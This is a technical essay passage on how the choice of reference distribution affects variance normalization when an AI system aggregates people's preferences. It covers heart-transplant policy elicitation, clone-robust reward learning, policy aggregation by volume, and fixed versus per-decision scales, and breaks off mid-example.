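The reference distribution then affects the variance only through the covariance matrix *C*. This is a table with the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features everywhere else. The variance of a person's utility is

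σ² = β′*C*β = Σ β*ᵢ*·β*ⱼ*·*Cᵢⱼ*.

If the features are uncorrelated and all have the same variance *c*, the variance of a person's utility is *c* times the sum of the squared coefficients. The standard deviation is then proportional to the Euclidean length of β, so scaling everyone's coefficients to length one is the same as variance normalization. For any other covariance matrix, the two methods give different relative weights to at least some people.

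For example, suppose Ida has coefficients (1, 0) and Jon has (0.6, 0.8), so that both lists have length one. If both features have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, Ida and Jon each have a standard deviation of 1. If the second feature's variance is 9, Ida's standard deviation is still 1, but Jon's is

√(0.6² × 1 + 0.8² × 9) = 2.47.

Variance normalization now gives Jon 0.40 times Ida's weight, while scaling to length one still treats them equally.

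Jon's weight also depends on the correlation between the features. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.5, his standard deviation is 1.22 and his weight is 0.82. If the correlation is −0.5, his standard deviation is 0.72 and his weight is 1.39. With a negative correlation, an option that is good on one feature tends to be bad on the other, so the two partly cancel out for Jon, who cares about both. Ida cares about only one feature, so the correlation doesn't affect her weight.

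Without restrictions on the features, the choice of distribution can make Ida's weight arbitrarily large or small relative to Jon's. Ida is indifferent between two options that differ only in the second feature, but Jon isn't. Giving up 4 units of the first feature to gain 3 of the second leaves Jon's utility unchanged, since 0.6 × 4 = 0.8 × 3, but changes Ida's. The pairwise ratios therefore range from zero to infinity.

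### Length-one coefficients in heart-transplant policy

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses coefficients like these. The researchers asked 26 people from academic communities to compare hypothetical results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each result was scored on six objectives: years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for socio-economically and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance each heart travels. An algorithm estimated each person's six coefficients from about 40 comparisons. The researchers then averaged the coefficients across people and trained an allocation policy to score well under those averages.

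The algorithm uses two scales for each person's coefficients because different parts of it need different scales. One scale makes the coefficients add up to one, and the other gives them a Euclidean length of one. For a single person, the choice is harmless because both scales represent the same preferences.

The choice of scale matters once the planner adds up people's utilities. Someone who cares only about life years has coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) on both scales. Someone who cares equally about all six objectives has coefficients of 0.17 each on the first scale and 0.41 each on the second. Switching to the second scale therefore multiplies her weight relative to the other person's by √6, or about 2.45.

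The two scales correspond to the two main methods of normalization, although the paper doesn't make this connection. The researchers rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better. If all the objectives could be at their worst together, or at their best together, a person's utility would run from 0 to the sum of her coefficients, so making the coefficients add up to one is range normalization over those hypothetical outcomes. Scaling the vector of coefficients to length one is variance normalization, provided the six objectives are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

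It isn't entirely clear which scale Zilberstein and colleagues used to combine people's lists. In an appendix, they define the group's function as the average of the length-one lists, but add that averaging "requires fixing a common normalization" and that one could instead average lists that sum to one. The averages they report, including 0.37 for life years and 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, add up to one. Applying these averages to the outcomes of the study's four policies reproduces the published utility scores, so the final function is on the sum-to-one scale. But they may have rescaled only the average, which would keep people's relative weights from the length-one scale, or rescaled each person's list before averaging, which would give people the relative weights of the sum-to-one scale.

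Even on the length-one scale, the match with variance normalization depends on an assumption about how the objectives vary, and the paper's own data don't support it. The four policies are the current US rules, a policy that always maximizes predicted life years, the researchers' own policy and an ideal policy with perfect foresight. Life years gained per heart range from 4.53 to 10.21, while survival on the waiting list only ranges from 87.3% to 87.6%. If each policy has equal probability, the standard deviations of the rescaled objectives are about 0.14 and 0.002. Variance normalization would then give someone who cares only about survival roughly 65 times the weight, per unit, of someone who cares only about life years. (The figure is rough because the published survival rates are rounded.)

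Scaling by how much the four available policies differ would be a strange way to run a transplant system. The policies hardly differ in survival, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points in survival would count about as much as 5.7 years of life per heart. Scaling to length one avoids this because it doesn't depend on how much the policies differ. It also suits the researchers' aim of learning preferences that remain usable when the available policies change.

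However, the scale still depends on the range the researchers chose for each objective. They let survival run from 50% to 100% and life years from 5 to 22. If they had started survival at 75%, each percentage point would have covered twice as much of its range. Someone who cares only about survival would have had twice as much weight per percentage point on either of the two scales, even though her preferences and the policies were the same.

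## Spreading probability evenly over options or policies

If a planner has no good reason to think one option more probable than another, she can give them all the same probability. Treutlein's counterexample does this, as do most of the calculations for Ana and Ben so far. The advantage is that nobody's forecast affects the weights. Ana and Ben may disagree about how likely S is, and a planner who used either forecast would be taking a side before adding up their utilities. With equal probabilities, she needs only a list of options and people's utilities, and anyone who has both can check her arithmetic.

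But the answer depends on how someone wrote the list. Suppose an AI system drafts 33 versions each of P, Q and R that differ only in wording, plus one S, so that S has a probability of 1%. If the system instead drafts 333 versions each of P, Q and R, and still one S, the probability of S falls to 0.1% and the winner changes from P to R. Ben gets a better outcome because of 900 extra rewordings, although the real alternatives and everyone's preferences are the same.

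This also lets people manipulate the list of options as well as their reported utilities. R wins once there are about 135 versions of each serious plan, so Ben could submit trivial variants of those plans. Ana could cancel the effect by submitting variants of S. Such copies don't affect range normalization, because it satisfies the condition on redundant options.

### Sharing weight among near-copies

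A planner can divide one plan's probability among its copies, but she first has to decide which plans are copies. Reworded plans are rarely identical, so she needs a measure of how similar two plans are.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train language models. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm turns their choices into a reward for each answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, explain that the standard algorithm ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the dataset. Every answer counts equally in that average, so adding near-copies of one answer can change the rewards of the others.

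They illustrate this with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance got the highest average reward on the original data, but after the researchers added near-copies, descriptions of art did. They built the example to show the effect and caution that it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, treats resistance to near-copies as a natural first benchmark for this kind of reward learning.

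Their remedy is to place all possible answers in a space and weight each answer by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. For example, if the space is a unit square, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its copy together have a weight of 0.42.

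However, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that this method can give nearly identical items very different weights, and that the weights jump when a copy becomes exact. In the example, the copy has a weight of 0.395 and the original only 0.025. As the copy slides along the edge towards the corner, the original's weight shrinks towards zero. When the two coincide, it jumps to 0.1875, half of their combined 0.375.

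This defect is harmless for variance normalization, as long as plans that lie close together have similar utilities. How a plan and its near-copy divide their joint weight then has almost no effect on Ben's variance, but the joint weight has to stay steady. Berriaud and Wattenhofer consider this requirement, which they call class continuity, but give it up because it conflicts with treating symmetric items alike and giving near-copies nearly equal weights. A planner who only wants to compute variances should keep class continuity.

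With either method, she still has to choose which space or distance to use, and neither makes S improbable. If P, Q, R and S lie at the four corners of a square, each gets a quarter of the space, no matter how many copies are clustered around P, Q and R. S then has a probability of 25% again, and P wins. An outlandish plan may even get more than an equal share, because it tends to lie far from other plans.

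### Policies as points in a polytope

An AI system often has to choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each state it may encounter. The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of states. With 243 states and six actions, there are about 10¹⁸⁹ deterministic policies, which pick one action in each state, and infinitely many stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with fixed probabilities.

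The standard model is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, and the probability of moving from each state to each other state after a given action. A policy's state-action occupancy measure records how often each combination of state and action occurs in the long run:

*d*(*s*, *a*) = lim (1/*T*) Σ Pr(state *s* and action *a* at time *t*),

where the sum runs over the first *T* steps and *T* grows without limit. (A second version counts early steps more heavily than late ones.) If *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward Ana gets each time the system takes action *a* in state *s*, her average reward under the policy, which researchers call her expected return, is

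*J* = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*)·*R*(*s*, *a*).

A set of numbers *d*(*s*, *a*) is a possible occupancy measure if none is negative, they add up to one, and the system enters each state as often as it leaves it:

Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) = Σ Pr(*s* | *s′*, *a′*)·*d*(*s′*, *a′*).

The left-hand sum runs over the actions available in *s*, and the right-hand sum over all states *s′* and actions *a′*. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that may have thousands of dimensions. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) points out that the polytope's corners correspond to deterministic policies.

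We can now define a uniform distribution over policies, in which the probability of any region of the polytope is proportional to its volume. Variance normalization then works as it did with features such as cost and safety, with the occupancy measure as the list of features and a person's rewards as her coefficients.

Ana and Ben's choice between four plans is the simplest case. It has one state with four actions, a policy is a lottery over the plans, and the polytope is a tetrahedron with a plan at each corner. If the planner draws lotteries uniformly from the tetrahedron, each person's variance is one-fifth of its value under equal probability on the four plans. The fraction is 1/(*m* + 1) with *m* options. Both standard deviations shrink by the same factor, so Ben's weight is still 0.105. In a single decision, relative weights are the same whether the planner spreads probability evenly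 over the options or over all lotteries between them.

### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses this volume to avoid adding up utilities, whose units are arbitrary. It replaces a policy's expected return for a person with the policy's rank, which is the share of the polytope that she likes no better. Let *F* be the cumulative distribution function of her expected return, so that *F*(*v*) is the share of the polytope that gives her at most *v*. A policy with expected return *J* then has rank *F*(*J*).

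Several voting methods carry over to these ranks:

- The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest sum of ranks.
- Under approval voting, a person approves a policy if its rank is at least some threshold, such as 0.9, and the policy with the most approvals wins.
- The max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest rank among all the people is as high as possible.
- The proportional veto core, an idea of the economist Hervé Moulin, lets a group with 30% of the people block a policy if they all prefer more than 70% of the volume to it.

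Alamdari and colleagues prove that the policy at the polytope's centre of mass always gives everyone a rank of at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, and that no choice of policy can guarantee more in general. They also find that approval voting is easy to compute for thresholds up to 1/*e*, given a way to measure volumes, but hard for thresholds above 7/8. For the hard cases they use integer programming, which was fast enough in their experiments.

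Ranks have no unit, so doubling Ben's rewards changes nothing. But ranks still depend on the reference distribution, so listing an action more than once still changes the result. Suppose one person wants action *x*, another wants action *y*, and nothing else matters to either. The max-quantile rule then gives each action half the time. If *x* is listed twice, it gets 71% of the time, and if it is listed nine times, it gets 93%. (With *k* copies of *x*, its share *t* satisfies *tᵏ* = 1/2.) Variance normalization does better here, because two people with exactly opposite preferences have the same relative weight under any distribution.

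Nor do ranks discard the strength of people's preferences. A ranking of all lotteries contains the same information as a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. Here is what the Borda rule chooses for Ana and Ben when it ranks lotteries by volume:

| Ben's utility for S | Borda rule | Variance normalization |
|---|---|---|
| S is not on the list | R for certain | R |
| −54 | R with probability 60%, P with 40% | P |
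| −540 | R with probability 22%, P with 78% | P |

The more Ben dreads S, the more of the lotteries are worse for him than P, because nearly all of them include some chance of S. When his utility for S is −54, P ranks above 85% of the lotteries and R above 98%, so moving from P to R gains him little by the rule's measure. He still loses influence because of S, though more gradually than under variance normalization.

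### What the warehouse experiments tested

Alamdari and colleagues tried these rules on a simulated inspection problem. Each of five warehouses is normal, risky or in the middle of an incident, which makes 243 states. At each step an inspector can visit one warehouse or none. An unvisited warehouse gets worse with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and a visit returns it to normal. Each person cares about certain warehouses. If one of these has an incident and the inspector doesn't visit it, that person loses between 100 and 250 points, times a personal multiplier. Everyone loses one point for each visit.

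In one version, five people care about one warehouse each, and in the other, ten people care about random sets of warehouses. The researchers rescaled everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over ten random instances. A lower Gini index means a more equal result. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the rescaled returns, and higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
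|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval at 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The rules based on volume are much fairer than the sum of raw returns, which gives one person almost no weight. But the personal multipliers ranged from 0.25 to the number of people, so one person's losses could count 20 times as much as another's in the first version and 40 times in the second. The experiment shows that adding up utilities without a common scale works badly. Whether ranks are better than a normalized sum remains open, because the researchers didn't test a normalized sum. Either range or variance normalization would have removed the multipliers almost entirely, because they apply to everything except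 the one-point cost of a visit.

### Two uniform distributions that disagree

An even spread over options and an even spread over lotteries give the same weights in a single decision, but not when one choice leads to another. Suppose the system's first move leads either to a single outcome or to a second state, where it can choose among nine other outcomes.

A deterministic policy specifies a first move and a choice in the second state, so there are 2 × 9 = 18 of them. Nine of the 18 lead to the single outcome, which has a probability of 1/2 if every deterministic policy is equally probable. These nine differ only in what they would do in a state they never reach, so they share one corner of the polytope, which has only ten corners, one for each outcome. If the planner instead draws uniformly by volume from the polytope, the single outcome has an average probability of 1/10.

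The difference can determine who wins. Kim rates the single outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. Leo rates two of those nine at 1 and everything else at 0.

| Uniform over | Kim's standard deviation | Leo's standard deviation | Leo's weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policies | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.59 | one of Leo's favourites |
| Volume | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.75 | Kim's favourite |

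Both distributions are uniform, and neither relies on a forecast. Weighting by volume has the advantage of ignoring instructions for states that never arise, but it gives the second move nine-tenths of the probability even if the nine outcomes that can follow it are nearly identical. Counting deterministic policies gives that move one half, however many outcomes can follow it. To choose between the two distributions, a planner would have to know which outcomes really differ, which is the same question that arose with near-copies.

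The difference also matters when software samples policies. Alamdari and colleagues estimated each person's return distribution from 500,000 random policies, but they don't say how they drew the policies. A simple method is to pick random probabilities for the actions in each state. In the example above, this gives the single outcome an average probability of 1/2, whereas the definition of rank by volume requires 1/10. It is unclear how much the sampling method would matter in the warehouse problem.

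### From volume to a sampler

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, spread weight evenly over options to study which ones a society should permit. They measure a set of options by counting them if there are finitely many, and by volume if the options form a polytope. A group can block an option if it unanimously prefers a large enough share of the alternatives and none of its members finds the option acceptable. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) also applies social choice to policies, which here write a statement piece by piece, but it evaluates them by people's utilities instead of by volume.

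Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, replace volume with a sampler, such as a language model that writes statements a divided group might agree on. The probability of a set of statements is the chance that the model produces one of them. A group can then block a statement if it prefers enough of the model's output to that statement.

This approach deliberately counts copies separately. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. A minority that makes up 5% of the group can block the insult if it prefers more than 95% of the output to it, and here it prefers 99%. If the planner merged the 99 neutral statements into one, each kind of statement would have a probability of one half, and the minority could no longer block the insult. A rule that ignores copies would also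 let a slight majority choose the insult, if everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable.

Procaccia co-wrote both this paper and the one on removing the effect of near-copies. The two are compatible because copies can arise for different reasons. The number of copies is meaningless if someone just happened to write a plan down 33 times. But when a process that everyone accepts produces neutral statements 99% of the time, that frequency is a measure of how unusual the insult is.

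Variance normalization wouldn't protect the minority either way. As in any choice between two options, the probabilities don't affect relative weights, so the slight majority wins.

For Ana and Ben, the veto rule depends much less on the probability of S than variance normalization does. Ben is half the group, so he can block P if he prefers more than half of the distribution to it. He prefers both Q and R to P. If P, Q and R are equally probable, Q and R together have two-thirds of the probability not assigned to S, so Ben can block P whenever S has a probability below 25%. Ana can block Q under the same condition, which leaves only R. Under variance normalization, R wins only if S has a probability below about 0.25%.

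### How many draws are enough

When a planner can't list every option, she has to estimate standard deviations from a sample. The typical relative error of an estimate from *N* independent draws is about

½·√((κ − 1)/*N*).

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by σ⁴. It is 3 for a bell curve, so 100 draws give an error of about 7%. Rare, extreme values make the kurtosis much larger. If S has a probability of 1% and P, Q and R share the rest equally, Ben's kurtosis is about 70. The formula then gives an error of 42% for 100 draws, and the planner would need about 6,900 draws to reduce it to 5%.

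The 42% figure understates how unreliable the estimate is, because 100 draws miss S about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366). The planner then sees only P, Q and R, gives Ben a weight near 1 and chooses R. When S does appear, she chooses P. Two planners using the same method and the same reference distribution could easily make different choices. With 1,000 draws, the chance of choosing the wrong option falls to about 0.3%.

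She could draw random lotteries over the 100 plans instead of single plans. Every lottery gives S a small probability, so the kurtosis of Ben's utility falls to about 7 and the error with 100 draws falls to 12%. The relative weights she is estimating stay the same. But to evaluate even one lottery, she would have to know Ben's utility for every plan in it, and then she could compute his standard deviation exactly.

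More draws don't help if the sampler never proposes S. A language model that suggests only plausible plans might produce only variations of P, Q and R, and Ben's weight would settle near 1. That is a good result for him, since nobody was going to choose S. But leaving out implausible plans can also exaggerate trivial preferences. Suppose keeping the local school open is worth 10 units to Mia, and she cares very little about anything else. Every plan the model suggests keeps the school open, so her standard deviation is only 0.1. If everyone else's is 1, each unit of her minor preferences counts ten times as much as a unit of anyone else's. If someone later proposes closing the school, her objection counts as 100 standard deviations and will almost certainly block the plan.

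Chooi and colleagues recognize that the people affected must find the distribution broadly acceptable. One option they suggest is a language model without the later training that tends to shift its politics. Another, which they use in their experiments, is to pick a voter's characteristics at random and prompt the model to answer from that voter's point of view. Sampling voters this way would include concerns like Mia's, but only about as often as people hold them. If one person in 1,000 shares her concern, a sample of 100 would miss it about 90% of the time.

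## Weighting options by how likely they are to arise

A planner can weight each option by how likely it is to come up, instead of spreading probability evenly. An outlandish plan like S then counts for less than one proposed every week. But she has to decide whose beliefs to use, and from when. She could use the beliefs she holds today, the beliefs she would have held before seeing any evidence, or a forecast of the decisions a particular system will face once it is in use.

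### Today's beliefs

A natural way to weight options is by how likely the decision-maker thinks she is to face them. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord decide against this because her beliefs change whenever she learns something, and the scale would change with them. If the scale is meant to describe how moral theories really compare, it shouldn't depend on what she happens to know.

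They consider the reply that the scale will vary from person to person anyway, because people have different beliefs, so it may seem no worse if it also varies over time. They answer that a changing scale leads to foreseeable regret, since a person may have to choose one option while knowing that she will then wish she had chosen another.

Suppose the AI system must choose between P, Q and R for Ana and Ben, and S is unavailable. Ben is a farmer whose next harvest is equally likely to be good or bad, and a bad one costs him 12 units whichever plan the system picks. Before the harvest, there are six possible outcomes, because each of the three plans could come with a good or bad harvest. Ben's variance over the six is 42, so his weight is 0.38 and P wins. After the harvest, only three outcomes are still possible. Ben's variance falls to 6, his weight rises to 1.02, and R wins whether the harvest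 was good or bad. A system that picks P beforehand can therefore be certain that it will prefer R afterwards, even though the harvest has no bearing on the choice between them.

The extra 36 in Ben's variance comes from comparing good harvests with bad ones, which is not a choice the system will ever have. In general, the variance over everything that might come up has two parts:

pooled variance = average variance within situations + variance of the situations' means.

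Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer a version of across-situation normalization that uses only the first part. They would take the variance within each set of options the decision-maker might face, then average these variances, weighting each by how likely she is to face that set. They don't want to pool all conceivable options, partly because on many moral views an option's value depends on what else is available. Averaging gives Ben a variance of 6 both before and after the harvest, so R wins both times.

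With two people, averaging makes it impossible for this kind of regret to be certain. The ratio of their average variances lies between the smallest and largest ratios in the separate situations, so if R would win in every situation, it also wins before the situation is known. But regret can still be very likely. Suppose there is a 4% chance that S will join the list. Ben's average variance is then 30.3 and his weight is 0.45, so P wins, even though there is a 96% chance that S will soon be ruled out and R will win instead.

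### A prior that never changes

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose keeping the scale fixed by using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before taking any evidence into account. Subjective Bayesians think reason allows people to start from different probabilities, so they would treat her prior as a fact about her psychology. Objective Bayesians think there are facts about what it should be. The three authors take no side and require only that she has some prior.

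Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the priors she had in the past. But we can think of a fundamental prior as a summary of how a person would respond to any evidence she might get. It isn't quite something she had in the past, since nobody has ever held beliefs free of all evidence.

A stronger objection is that using the prior prevents regret only by disregarding later evidence that seems relevant. Suppose S has a prior probability of 1%, with the rest divided equally among P, Q and R, and the planner later proves that S is physically impossible. Ben's weight stays at 0.41, so P still wins over Ben's preference because of a plan that the planner knows can't happen.

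Gustafsson also objects to using current beliefs. He argues that this effectively leads back to within-situation normalization, since a person about to choose knows which options she has. His argument holds for her final decision, but if she expects to face a thousand more, the present one contributes only about a thousandth of the average, so her scale changes slowly and isn't reset each time.

Another problem is that nobody can write down a fundamental prior. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge that across-situation methods are much harder to use than within-situation ones, because one has to know roughly where an option lies among all possible options. They reply that they are offering a criterion for what is correct to do, and that which rules people should try to follow is a separate question. That distinction is reasonable in philosophy, but a planner who has to give an AI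 system weights needs numbers. For Ana and Ben, the winner changes when the probability of S passes about 0.25%, and it's hard to see how anyone could find out whether a mind without evidence would put S above or below that figure.

Some priors don't even produce a usable variance. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a theory with no best or worst option can still have a finite variance if extreme values become improbable quickly enough. Suppose the possible values are 2, 4, 8 and so on without end. If each is one-eighth as probable as the one before, the variance is 1.56, but if each is one-quarter as probable, the variance is infinite and the theory's weight is zero. Whether total utilitarianism gets any weight could therefore depend on the probabilities that the prior assigns to enormous populations, which are even harder to determine than the probability of S.

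A group could avoid most of these problems by recording, when it adopts the scale, how likely it thinks each option is to arise, and then keeping to those estimates so that the scale stays fixed. The estimates would be ordinary beliefs that people can state and check, and they would exclude any option already known to be impossible.

### When people disagree about what will come up

A group also has to deal with its members' differing beliefs. Suppose Ana gives S a probability of 1% and Ben gives it 0.1%, and both divide the rest equally among P, Q and R.

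| Probability of S used | Ben's weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's, 1% | 0.41 | P |
| Ben's, 0.1% | 0.82 | R |
| Ordinary average, 0.55% | 0.51 | P |
| Geometric average, 0.32% | 0.62 | P |
| Each person's own, for her or his own standard deviation | 0.82 | R |

Ana does best if the planner uses her beliefs, and Ben does better with his own beliefs than with Ana's. Both ways of averaging favour Ana. If the planner uses each person's own beliefs, Ben gains weight simply because he thinks what he dreads is unlikely, even though the method looks even-handed. If he were the one who put S at 1%, his weight would be about 0.41.

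Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think variance normalization adds no new difficulty here, because Broome's result already shows that anyone who combines preferences must use one shared set of probabilities.

This reply doesn't distinguish between two kinds of probability. Broome's result concerns how likely states of the world are, which affects how good an option is, while a reference distribution concerns how likely options are to arise. If the results of P, Q and R are certain, the planner needs no probabilities of the first kind, and she can apply range normalization once she has a list of options. To apply variance normalization, she must also decide how much weight to give S and the others. So in choices without risk, variance normalization does create a problem that range normalization avoids.

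A disagreement about probabilities can also matter more in a reference distribution than in an option's expected value. Suppose choosing R carried a small risk of ending up with S. Raising that risk from 0.1% to 1% would lower R's expected value to Ben by about half a unit. The same change to the probability of S in the reference distribution halves his weight.

In one respect, though, a shared reference distribution is less demanding than shared beliefs about outcomes. Imposing shared beliefs can overrule a unanimous preference, as in Brandl's example, where two people both wanted a bet that each was 90% sure of winning. Imposing a reference distribution can't do this as long as everyone's variance is finite. Each person who isn't indifferent then has a positive weight, so the planner still chooses anything that everyone prefers. Ana and Ben could agree on a distribution without changing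 their beliefs, but since the distribution determines their weights, they would be bargaining over how much each of them counts.

### Resetting the scale for each decision

Within-situation normalization requires no forecast because it uses only the available options. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer it, although MacAskill and Ord argued for across-situation normalization in their paper with Cotton-Barratt. Their first reason is that it deals better with what they call infectious incomparability, the worry that a little credence in a theory that can't compare some options would leave a decision-maker unable to rank anything. Their second is that people can apply it, since a decision-maker usually has a rough idea of the options in front of her but almost no idea how they compare with every conceivable option.

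The main cost appears when there are only two options. As with Lockhart's principle, the method then reduces to majority rule, whatever statistic the planner equalizes. To show where this leads, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use three theories with credences of 40%, 30% and 30%. Here they are as three groups of people:

| Option | First group (40%) | Second group (30%) | Third group (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
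| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the choice is between A and B, the first and third groups prefer B, so B wins by 70% to 30%. Between B and C, the first and second groups prefer C, so C also wins by 70% to 30%. Between A and C, the second and third groups prefer A, so A wins by 60% to 40%. The planner therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

Now suppose she sets the scale once, giving all three options equal probability. Each group's utilities are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so the groups need no rescaling relative to one another. The average utilities are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C. She chooses C over A even though 60% of people prefer A, because they prefer it by only one unit, while the other 40% prefer C by two. There is no cycle, because each option has the same average utility in every decision.

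When the planner's pairwise choices among A, B and C form a cycle, whoever sets the order of comparisons can obtain any of the three. If the planner first compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, the result is C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B.

A group with such preferences may also lose money. If it starts with A, it should be willing to pay a small fee to switch to B, another to switch to C, and a third to switch back to A, leaving it where it started but with three fees paid. MacAskill and colleagues doubt this argument, citing work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed on how people with cyclical preferences can avoid such losses. Gustafsson replies that Ahmed's defence fails if the person uses even a minimal form of backward induction, which means working out her last choice first and reasoning back from it. Even if Ahmed is right, his argument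 wouldn't solve the problem of the official who controls the order of decisions.

Using one scale across situations also lets some decisions matter more to a person than others. Suppose Nora and Omar disagree about two yes-or-no questions. The gap in utility between the two answers is 9 units for Nora and 1 for Omar on the first question, and 1 for Nora and 9 for Omar on the second. If the planner resets the scale for each question, both are ties, and tossing a coin for each gives each of them an expected gain of 5. If the planner uses one scale for both questions, Nora wins the first and Omar wins the second, so each gains 9 rather than an expected 5.

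MacAskill and colleagues again reply that there is no fact about which of two incomparable theories has more at stake, but this doesn't answer the case of Nora and Omar. We can tell from Nora's own utility function that the first question matters nine times as much to her as the second, without comparing her with Omar. Resetting the scale discards that information.

The practical argument for within-situation methods is also weaker for a planner than for a person in moral doubt. If the planner's organization makes the same kinds of decisions every year, she can estimate each person's average variance from a sample of past cases instead of surveying every conceivable option.

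### Small groups with enormous stakes

Resetting the scale protects people from a tiny group with extreme preferences. In a choice between two options, 0.1% of people can't outvote everyone else, however much they care.

An across-situation scale doesn't guarantee this. Suppose every decision has two equally probable options. Most people care equally about every decision, but a small group cares about only one in a million, and everyone else opposes the group in that decision. The group's average variance is so small that, after normalization, its gap in that decision is 2,000 standard deviations, compared with 2 for everyone else. The group then needs to make up only about 0.1% of the population to get its way. If the planner averages standard deviations instead of variances, it needs only about one person in a million.

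A defender can again appeal to equal say, as with the theory on which very few options violate rights. But in this decision, the scale helps a few extremists overrule everyone else.

In return for accepting this risk, the planner gets independence of irrelevant alternatives. Here that means removing a losing option shouldn't change the winner, a condition MacAskill and colleagues call contraction consistency. An across-situation scale meets this condition because the remaining options keep the same totals. A within-situation scale violates it, as the example above shows. When A, B and C are all available, each group has the same spread and C wins, but without B, A wins.

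MacAskill and colleagues give a similar example about a manager who is torn between three moral views and has three job applicants, A, B and C. Under the Borda rule, he should hire C when all three apply, but B if A withdraws. They say the same considerations apply to variance normalization. They find it reasonable to be troubled by this, and even to choose an across-situation method because of it, but on balance they think the problems of across-situation methods are worse.

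A planner who adds up utilities can't have both independence and complete protection if some people's utilities are unlimited. On a fixed scale, some pair of options will always differ so much in utility for a small group that the group outweighs everyone else. To prevent this in every decision, she would have to shrink the group's utilities whenever such a pair came up, so the scale would no longer be fixed.

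She can have some of both if everyone's utilities are bounded. Under range normalization over all the options that might come up, nobody's utility gap between two options can exceed 1. A group of 0.1% can then overrule everyone else only if the others' average gap is less than about 0.001. This is useful protection if ordinary disagreements cover a good part of people's ranges, but much less useful if the options include catastrophes, because ordinary disagreements may then be smaller than a thousandth of the range.

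Gustafsson argues that the difficulty affects every method that avoids comparing stakes between theories. If there are two options and the theories disagree, such a method can only follow the more credible theory, unless it takes account of options that are no longer available. But following the more credible theory each time leads to the plan described earlier, which is worse according to both theories. A method must therefore either permit such plans or let unavailable options affect the choice. The second seems less bad for a group that has agreed on its weights in advance.

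A losing option is easier to deal with if it's worse for everyone than another available option, because the planner can leave it out when computing variances. S is worse than R for both Ana and Ben, so the planner leaves it out and R wins. This doesn't remove the cycle between A, B and C, however, because none of them is worse than another for everyone.

### What a deployed system will face

A developer who is about to release an AI system could base the reference distribution on the decisions the system is likely to face once people are using it. Ana and Ben may never agree on a prior, but they can check this distribution against records of past requests. In a sample of a thousand options from those records, they would find S about ten times if it made up 1% of the options and about once if it made up 0.1%.

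The developer has to count the options the system faces, not just the ones it chooses. If the distribution covered only its choices and it always chose R, Ana's and Ben's utilities would both have zero variance, and neither person would have a defined weight.

Adding a few mistakes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system chooses R 99% of the time and P the other 1%. With only these two options in the distribution, Ben's weight is the ratio of Ana's gap to his, or 2/3, which is the weight at which R and P tie. If the system occasionally chooses Q instead of P, his weight is 4/3, and R ties with Q. The rarity of the mistakes doesn't matter, because their probability scales both standard deviations by the same factor. Ben's weight would depend entirely on which mistake the system makes. Counting the options it turns down avoids this, and also fits the voting-power theorem, which weights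 options by how often they are available.

But even the options a system faces depend on its earlier choices. The weights determine its policy, which determines the situations it meets, and those situations determine the weights.

Suppose a system manages a town's repair crew, which can work from a northern or a southern base. Nora prefers the northern base and Omar the southern one, each by 10 units on their own utility scale. Hundreds of smaller decisions follow, and which ones come up depends on the base. These later decisions determine nearly all of each person's average standard deviation.

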